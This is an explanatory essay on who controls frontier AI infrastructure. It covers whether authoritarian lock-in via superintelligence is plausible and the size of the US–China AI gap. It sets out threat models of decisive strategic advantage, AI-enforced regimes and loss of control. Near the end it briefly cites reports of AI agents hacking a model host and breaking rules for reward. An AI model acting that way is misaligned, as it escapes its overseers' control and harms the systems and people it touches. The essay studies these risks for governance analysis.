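# Who should control AGI: governments or private companies, and what if an authoritarian state gets superintelligence first?

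## What is there to control, and who controls it now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, including strategy and research. Most of the work to build either happens in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. At the end of 2025, the five labs with the most computing power were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five are American-owned, and none belongs to a government.

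Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" (reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*), but on November 30 OpenAI's leaders, in *People must remain in control of the future*, still described it as yet to come. The newest frontier model in early December was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful.

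### The layers of core AI infrastructure

Core AI infrastructure is everything needed to build or run a frontier model: chips, data centres, electric power, model weights, training methods and skilled staff. A state can control some of these more easily than others. Officials can find and close a data centre within a day, though they would need years to build another like it. Model weights are harder to contain because they are computer files. Copying them takes hours, and nobody can be sure afterwards of having recalled every copy.

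Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Neither manufactures its own chips. Factories in Taiwan, mainly TSMC's, make most of them with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. So the US government could seize Nvidia's designs and still get no chips without Taiwanese and Dutch cooperation. Copying the whole supply chain is harder still. China's government and companies have invested heavily in trying, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, attribute the poor results to lithography equipment that Chinese firms can neither produce nor import. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. A well-placed state can easily stop shipments,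 but that only halts growth in computing capacity, because chips already in place keep working.

Data centres are the layer a government can reach most directly. The largest known system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. Sites that large are hard to hide: Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, tracks them with satellite images and permit records, and intelligence agencies have better tools. Police can close a site, and a utility can cut its power. But US cloud companies often build abroad, where only the host government has police. Companies have also begun to spread a single training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, so closing one site may not end the run. A government that wanted to build its own data centre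 would need billions of dollars, many scarce chips and a very large power supply. Companies take the biggest sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has a copy of them can run the model. The labs own their weights, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to other labs' models through their cloud services, so some copies sit on machines the labs don't own. A government could order a lab or its cloud provider to hand over the files, and a foreign intelligence service could try to steal them. The lab would still have its own copy in either case. A thief would need a data centre to run a large model for many users. Weights are close to impossible to withdraw once copies have spread, as they already have for open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download.

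Training methods include how to prepare data, how to design the model, and which experiments failed. This knowledge is held in code, internal documents and people's memories, and it is expensive to discover. Epoch estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and a smaller part to final training runs. A rival who obtained the results of those experiments would avoid most of that spending. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, lists how to protect such secrets and the model weights among its open research questions.

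Nobody owns a lab's researchers, who can resign and take what they know with them. A government that seized a lab against its employees' wishes might end up with a working model and few people able to build the next one. It also could not easily recruit replacements from universities, whose share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite.

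### How much belongs to companies, and how much to governments

Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, is the layer with the best data. Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and classified each by owner. Companies' share of total performance in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Systems with mixed ownership or heavy state funding make up the rest.

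Epoch AI reports that the public sector's computing capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

The dataset behind these shares covers only 10 to 20% of all existing capacity. The true private share may well be higher, because governments publish details of their machines and companies often do not. For the question of control, it matters more that public bodies can rent capacity they do not own, and many private systems are open to them through cloud services.

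According to newer estimates from Epoch AI, based on counting chips by owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held the most because of its TPUs. Epoch gives no separate figure for governments, but the remaining 29% includes Chinese companies, xAI and smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave as well as every public laboratory, so governments' share cannot be large.

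Some categories that sound public are mostly private. "Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of these projects. Its "China" category likewise refers to companies based in China and doesn't imply that the Chinese state owns the chips. Governments are trying to add more computing infrastructure, though. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts more government-backed infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

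Labs can use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the computing capacity used by the five leading labs in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match that capacity. The last column of the table is based on Epoch's notes about who supplies each lab.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | Whose chips |
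|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Mostly its own |

The ranking is uncertain (the range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million), but the right-hand column matters for nationalization, the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. If the US government nationalized OpenAI or Anthropic, it would acquire weights, code, employment contracts and rental agreements, but hardly any data centres. A government that wanted computing power could instead go to the cloud companies and leave the labs alone, since much of the world's AI compute serves users other than the labs.

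Money explains most of the shift to private ownership. The most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the price of Colossus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. US public spending on AI contracts and grants came to roughly $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. The two figures measure different things, and public spending in recent years may have been above that average, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

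Because companies disclose less than public laboratories do, the shift increasingly leaves governments without data on the AI infrastructure inside their own borders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that states could require companies to report their total capacity and the size of their largest systems. This would be a modest rule, but most stronger forms of control would depend on it.

### Owning, directing and vetoing

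Arguments about who controls AI tend to conflate three powers. Owning a data centre or a company means holding title to it and a claim on its profits. Directing it means deciding what it does, such as which model to train and who may use it. A veto is the narrower power to forbid a particular use.

The power to own, direct or veto AI is often split between different parties. Anthropic directs chips that belong to Amazon. A government with a small non-voting stake in a lab would own part of it but direct nothing. Kalash (2026) recommends this arrangement in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, with a ring-fenced public fund holding the shares and its voting rights capped or suspended. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its equity. Kalash also notes that ownership could weaken a veto, because a state that profits from a company has less reason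 to investigate it or to enforce competition law against it.

Export controls show that a state can have the veto without owning anything. The US government doesn't own Nvidia's chips or run the company, yet since 2022 it has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by making versions for the Chinese market that were designed to comply with the rules, including the H800 and the H20. But smugglers still get some chips through, enough that Epoch estimates their number separately, and the power to block sales doesn't let Washington make Nvidia build something it doesn't want to build.

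Kalash argues that the nationalization of AI has already begun, if the term is defined broadly to include equity stakes, procurement, export controls and security vetoes. This growth of state control without full ownership is usually called soft nationalization.

### National control and democratic control

National control is a government's power to decide how people build and use an AI system, whoever owns it. Democratic control is national control that is answerable to legislatures, courts and voters. The two can differ even in a democracy, though people there often treat them as the same. If a president directed a lab by a classified order that no court reviewed and few legislators saw, the country would have national control of AI but very little democratic control.

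Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could (exchange reproduced in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). He said he would prefer some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he expected to take years to arrange. In a November post, he repeated that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*).

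Obsolete replies that companies use the word too loosely. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to the written principles that guide its models, but the company alone decided what to do with their answers. On this view, a democratic process would have to begin with the question of whether anyone should build AGI at all. This is a reasonable objection to the companies, and it applies equally to a government that launched its own AGI programme without asking its voters.

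### The two claims in dispute

One common argument for state control is that private control of this infrastructure is unacceptable, because unelected executives should not make decisions with such consequences for everyone. OpenAI answers that competition between companies gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, although it grants in the same text that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. *AI supremacy* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, holds that no single corporation or state should have unilateral control, which rules out the present owners but does not make a case for any one government.

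The other claim is that an authoritarian state may get superintelligence first unless democratic governments take charge. People who make this claim fear lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime's rule, becomes practically impossible to reverse. Barnett and Scher list a stable, global authoritarian regime among the catastrophes that advanced AI could cause, but they reject a US government race for superintelligence as too dangerous a way to prevent it.

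Either claim could be true without the other. Private control might be illegitimate even if there were no foreign rival. A close rival would be a reason to move fast, but that supports state control only if a government can move faster than the companies it takes over, or better protect model weights and methods from theft.

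## What could an authoritarian state do with superintelligence that others lacked?

An authoritarian state that alone possessed superintelligence, and could control it, might be able to defeat every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, and to govern its own people without their cooperation. No dictatorship has had either power. Together they could make the regime permanent, an outcome called lock-in, because dictatorships have so far ended through foreign defeat or internal change. This scenario is hypothetical, and the argument for it depends on a chain of steps, some much better supported than others.

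### From a lead in AI to power over other states

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who expect such an advantage think a state would gain it.

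The process starts when AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research. The supply of human experts then no longer limits the pace, and the systems may also ease shortages of computing power by designing better chips. Each improvement makes the next one quicker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the early stages of this feedback may already be visible, since AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

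A lead of months could matter if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that state A automates its AI research six months before state B, and that automation makes research ten times as fast. By the time B does the same, A has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. But if B has similar resources, it can follow the same path and reach each level six months after A did. A's superiority is therefore temporary unless A uses those six months to stop B or to build something that B cannot match in time.

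*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that superintelligence could give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could destroy a rival's critical infrastructure in a sudden cyberattack or overwhelm its forces with advanced drones, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the rival could not retaliate, because AI would have located its submarines and mobile launchers, and missile defences would stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

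Superintelligence would also give the state economic superiority, because AI agents can do the work of employees. A country's output would then depend less on its population and more on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI.

Finally, the leading state would use its advantage to shut down every other AI programme by threat or attack, which would make a lead of months permanent.

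None of these steps depends on how the leading state is governed. A regime that could dominate the world might not want to. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, finds it unclear whether even Hitler or Stalin aimed to control the entire world. But even a regime that only wanted to keep other states from threatening it would have a strong reason to stop them from building superintelligence, because a foreign superintelligence would be a serious threat to any government.

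### Ruling without people who can refuse

Every ruler depends on soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes, and workers to produce what the state consumes. They rarely all refuse at once, but a ruler who knows they might has a reason to limit what he demands.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) distinguishes two ways a regime can fall to its own people. Essential supporters such as the army can launch a coup or stand aside while somebody else does, or rebels can win even though those supporters stay loyal. If AI systems that reliably pursued the regime's goals did the work of the army and the security services, there would be no essential supporters left to change sides. There would still be rebels, but the regime could build enough loyal machines to outnumber them.

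The check would weaken well before AI had replaced everyone. A government that automated its censors and part of its police would need fewer loyal people and could choose them more carefully. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher quoted by 80,000 Hours, lists lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors in every public place among the technologies that could support such a regime. Ord points out that the internet and encrypted messages give dissidents new tools, but he thinks there is a credible chance that the balance will shift towards control.

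The best evidence from present-day AI concerns facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combined records of government purchases from AI companies with data on local protests from news reports. Simply comparing places would mislead, because officials buy more surveillance equipment where they expect trouble. The paper therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has little else to do with what the police buy. The paper found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Where they had bought more of it, weather that normally brings people onto the streets led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both the state and commercial customers.

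### Succession and lock-in

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the lock-in argument in a book chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he starts by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether these cases were just good luck.

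Caplan argues that a regime lasts only if it can solve the problem of succession, which means finding new leaders who believe in it as firmly as the old ones did. This is hard while freer countries exist, because the regime must either let its future leaders learn from those countries, which weakens their belief, or fall dangerously behind. He concludes that the main dangers are any technology that helps to solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government, which would leave nothing to compare the regime with. In another extract on Econlib, he suggests that a regime could defend itself with genetic tests, since political orientation is partly inherited.

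Superintelligence could create both of Caplan's dangers. A decisive strategic advantage would let the regime remove or control the countries its people might envy, and an AI successor would not need persuading. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AGI with the power to enforce a constitution. Its owners would keep copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. This would be like letting the US Supreme Court ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant and requiring it to accept their answer.

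Some evidence suggests that succession matters less than Caplan thinks. In an analysis cited by Finnveden and his co-authors, the researcher Anders Sandberg calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first. But AI that replaced soldiers and officials would also prevent some of those losses of power, which Sandberg's figure doesn't account for.

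*AGI and Lock-in* goes much further than Caplan, claiming that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years. The argument has three parts.

- **Preserving the values.** Digital records can last indefinitely if there are enough copies. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, and that the errors are independent. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong at that point is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. An AGI could also store far more than a written text can, including judgments about cases that its makers never considered.
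- **Acting on them faithfully.** AI systems that keep learning might change their goals as they learn. For important decisions, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system, or take a majority vote among many systems with different experiences.
- **Preventing disruption.** An institution that was already dominant could watch everybody else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. New technology has overturned old orders before, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism, but a regime that didn't mind stagnation could halt research.

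The regime could start with only the capabilities it needs to secure itself for a few decades, and use that time to develop the means to last for centuries.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim that these things would be feasible, but they say little about how likely they are. They are least sure of the claim about faithful action, since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals it is given. Their claim about survival also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution. A single regime would have to reach that position by force or threat, so the lock-in argument applies to it only if it has already gained a decisive strategic advantage.

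Few people have estimated the probability of lasting totalitarianism. Caplan, in a chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork, and it covers every route to such a government, with or without AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would eventually end. Caplan's estimate also includes regimes that eventually end, though, so the two are partly about different risks. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, also considers lock-in not particularly likely, because the regime would face serious technical challenges and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. Those obstacles are a good reason to doubt that a regime with today's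 technology could achieve lock-in, but they are less reassuring if the regime has superintelligence, which would be useful mainly for overcoming them.

### The risk as a chain of probabilities

For an authoritarian state to dominate the world permanently through superintelligence, five things have to happen. The risk is the product of their probabilities, each one conditional on those before it:

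P(permanent domination) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(C | S, A) × P(D | S, A, C) × P(L | S, A, C, D)

The vertical bar means "given that", and the table defines the letters. All of the table's numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. The central values multiply to 0.016, or 1.6%. The last column shows how that result changes when one factor moves between its low and high values and the others stay fixed.

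| Factor | Central value | Low and high values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: somebody builds superintelligence | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.95 | 1.2% to 1.9% |
| A: an authoritarian state has it first | 0.2 | 0.05 and 0.4 | 0.4% to 3.2% |
| C: its makers keep control of it | 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6% to 2.6% |
| D: the lead becomes decisive | 0.4 | 0.05 and 0.8 | 0.2% to 3.2% |
| L: the regime uses it to dominate for good | 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6% to 2.6% |

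Doubling any factor doubles the result, so a factor's importance depends on how far it could reasonably move. In this example, whether the lead becomes decisive has the widest range, because well-informed people disagree about it so sharply, and it changes the result sixteenfold. Whether an authoritarian state gets there first comes next, with an eightfold change. The result is about 0.006% if every factor takes its low value and about 19% if every factor takes its high value. That range is too wide to settle how worried to be, but the calculation helps two people who disagree find the step they disagree about.

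The factors also affect one another. If AI improved itself very rapidly, a lead would be more likely to be decisive, but developers would have less time to test each new system and would be more likely to lose control. Someone who raises D because they expect such rapid improvement should probably lower C.

A bad outcome outside this chain is that a regime could use AI to make itself impossible to remove from power at home, without dominating anyone abroad. It would need AI capable and obedient enough to replace its soldiers and officials, and enough weapons to deter an invasion, but it would not need to be first or have a decisive lead. This seems more likely than world domination because it requires less. On Caplan's account, it would also be less stable, since the regime's future leaders could still see how people live elsewhere.

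### Would the lead be decisive?

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle. The political scientist James Fearon, as summarised by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. An attacker would have to find almost all of its rival's weapons and be certain that it had, because a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's largest cities. Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better placed to judge this than gorillas are to judge how humans might defeat them. Their reply is a fair reason not to rule out a disarming strike, but it isn't evidence that one would work.

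Nuclear deterrence also offers less protection against a rival that dominates by non-nuclear means. A government whose power grid has failed in a cyberattack might well choose not to launch nuclear missiles in response, since it would be destroyed in return. The rival could then subdue it without attacking its nuclear forces.

Some analysts expect any advantage to be short-lived because a rival could steal the leader's model weights and methods. The leader could use its own AI to improve security, but AI is also good at breaking into computers, so it is hard to say which side would benefit more.

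The time needed for physical production is a stronger reason to doubt that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage. AI might design a new missile defence very quickly, but somebody would still have to make the parts, test the system and deploy it across a country. Those who expect a decisive advantage think AI would automate industry too, but ordinary factories would first have to make the equipment for the robot factories, which would take time. A state with a six-month lead might not finish before its rivals caught up, unless it could also slow them down.

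Rivals might also act during that time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any state that bids for AI dominance to face sabotage, from cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over AI research that looks harmless, and they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. But they also think a government might risk war if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. In that case, war might break out before the lead became decisive.

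These obstacles are much greater for a strategic monopoly than for subnuclear dominance. A short lead could plausibly give a state great power to coerce others, but it is far less clear that the state could disarm them all.

### Would nationality matter if nobody could control the system?

Everything so far assumes that the regime's AI does what the regime wants. According to Amadori and colleagues, this is where those who expect superintelligence to give its developer dominance disagree with those who expect humanity to lose control of it. If the second group is right, it matters little whether the system was built in Beijing or California, because it would pursue its own goals in either case.

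There are grounds for this worry. Rendall and colleagues cite reports of OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, superintelligent or not, at 50% or more. A dictator has as much to fear from such a system as anyone else, and possibly more if he has given it control of his army.

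The chance that a regime would lose control of its AI lowers the risk of permanent authoritarian rule but doesn't remove it. Control might succeed, and then the owner's intentions would matter enormously. A regime might also stop at AI that it could still control. Finnveden and his co-authors base their lock-in argument on AI of roughly human level and say that superintelligence does not seem important to it. A cautious dictator could therefore use AGI to secure his rule at home and go no further, although he would then have to worry about other countries that went further.

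### Would a democracy with the same advantage remain one?

Some people hope that democracies will develop superintelligence first and use their position well. Dario Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand and are strong enough to resist autocracies. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer its adversaries a deal once its victory is certain, promising not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits.

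Elected leaders, like dictators, depend on people who can refuse. A president who wants to ignore a court ruling or cancel an election needs officials and soldiers to go along with it. If AI did their work, democracies and dictatorships alike would lose that protection, and whoever directed the AI might be able to seize power. Dafoe warns that advanced AI could shift power from the public to leaders and leave democracies open to totalitarian takeover. Amadori and colleagues find it unclear whether the winner of an AI race could remain internally stable.

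Caplan feared that exaggerated warnings of catastrophe would lead people to create a world government, which would then turn totalitarian. A democratic alliance that used superintelligence to shut down every other AI programme would hold much of the power he worried about, even if it had good reasons for taking that power.

A democracy would still start from a better position. It already has courts, an opposition, and elections that can replace its leaders peacefully. These are no guarantee, but a dictatorship would have to create them from scratch, when its ruler had less need than ever to give up power. The methods that could preserve a dictator's wishes could also preserve a democratic constitution. Finnveden and his co-authors list a rule that future decisions must be made democratically among the things AGI could lock in, and they suggest that an institution could resist all change except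 through a few approved means, such as voting. A government would have to adopt such limits while its officials and soldiers could still refuse to serve a leader who rejected the limits.

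## How likely is an authoritarian state to get there first?

China is the only authoritarian state with companies near the frontier of AI. By the most recent estimates, its best models are about six to nine months behind the best American ones, and it has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. An American lab is therefore more likely to build superintelligence first, especially if it comes within the next few years. Chinese labs have stayed close partly by using American chips and learning from American models, but neither is likely to put them ahead.

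Other authoritarian states are less likely than China to get there first. Epoch AI places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. Russia has language models but no lab near the frontier, and sanctions limit its access to chips. It could more plausibly steal or sabotage another country's AI than build superintelligence first. The Gulf monarchies have money and energy, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres. But they depend on American chips, which they need Washington's permission to import. Even without a frontier lab, they could gain influence by hosting data centres and investing in AI.

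### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually express the gap between American and Chinese AI in months, by asking how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

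Part of that variation comes from the method. Labs release models every few weeks or months, so two models rarely have the same score. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can count back to the nearest American model that scored higher than the Chinese one, count back to the nearest that scored lower, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores. The choice can change the answer by months. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was therefore between five and eight months behind, even without allowing for measurement error. Its confidence interval ran from 148 to 159, which included the score of GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI released that same week.

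Epoch also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This gap measures how soon any government with enough chips, including Russia's, can run a model as good as today's best without stealing it. It is not a gap between countries, because American companies publish some open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed.

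Government testers have reached similar or larger figures. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 three to six months behind. Neither CAISI nor DeepSeek is a neutral judge, but they agree that there is a gap.

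The gap may be larger on tasks that a model must carry out by itself over many steps. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking did worse on such cyber and software tasks than GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were already several months old. This finding matters more than most benchmark results because automated AI research would consist largely of long software tasks.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives a much smaller gap of 2.7%, and Caixin Global (2026) reported on that basis that the difference between the top American and Chinese models had largely closed. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote each. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. If the points work as chess ratings do, a 39-point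 lead means people would choose the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, people's choices would be the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6%.

Arena also measures which answers people prefer, mostly to questions that both models can handle. Two models can score nearly the same on Arena even if only one of them can complete a week-long programming project. The same caution applies to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in which the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

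Other evidence from the autumn suggests the gap is growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, reports that the gap could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of that difference is due to a recent change in how the index works. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours in December, still puts the gap at six and a half months.

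### What a lag of months means

Suppose that the length of the tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every four months. If a country is m months behind, the longest task its AI can do is then 2^(−m/4) times as long as the longest task the leader's AI can do. For example, if the leader's AI could do a job that takes a person 40 hours, the follower's could do a 20-hour job with a lag of four months, a 12-hour job with a lag of about seven months, and an 8-hour job with a lag of about nine months.

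The calculation assumes that the lag is the same on every measure. The range of four to seven months comes from cyber tests, and Chinese models could be further behind in research and closer in conversation. The calculation also assumes that both countries improve at the same rate. If they do, the follower stays the same number of months behind, but the difference in hours doubles every four months too.

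China would have to overtake the United States to reach superintelligence first. Suppose the United States is two years away and China is six months behind it. China would need to make 30 months' worth of progress in 24 months, which means moving 25% faster than the United States for the whole two years, just to arrive at the same time.

### More chips

China would have to do this with far less compute. Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power from AI chips delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by the electricity the chips need. Epoch's estimates by location imply that the United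 States has about seven times as much compute as China, while 80,000 Hours says sixteen times.

American export controls are one cause of the difference. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell China any chip above certain performance limits. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, because foreign factories use American technology to make them. Other controls restrict the machines and specialised memory China would need to make its own advanced chips.

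Even so, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the compute in the country. Smuggling has left traces in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes how smugglers have used shell companies, fake compliance audits and middlemen in Southeast Asia. The Chip Security Act, which was moving through the US Congress in March 2026, would put tracking technology in the chips.

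Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally allowed such rentals as late as April 2026. The Commerce Department has since tightened them. According to Tom's Hardware, data centres in the region had spare capacity by late November, and the Chinese lab Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. This is some of the best evidence that the controls slow Chinese labs, although it rests on a few weeks of press reports.

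Domestic production will not fill the gap soon. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful, so Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China can make in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's manufacturer also lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it can't fit as many transistors into the same area as TSMC can. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

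Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI calls their software unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. DeepSeek V4 shows how hard it is to judge the chips' progress. Reuters reported that Huawei chips did some of the model's training, but Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages. Huawei didn't specify whether its chips did the first and most expensive stage.

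The United States could narrow the gap by selling China more chips. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved customers in China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the processing power of Huawei's 2026 output. American licensing decisions could therefore affect China's computing power over the next two years more than anything Huawei does.

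### Training on a rival's outputs

A second way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate the answers of a better one. The developer collects these answers by sending the better model a large number of questions, often through many accounts. It gets some of the results of its rival's expensive experiments without repeating them. Labs try to prevent this by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning.

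According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that America's advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation eliminates roughly half of it. The estimate is only approximate because it depends on knowing how much progress a given amount of compute produces. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress comes from distillation, and China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. If the estimate is even roughly right, better defences at American labs could widen the gap by several months without any new export controls.

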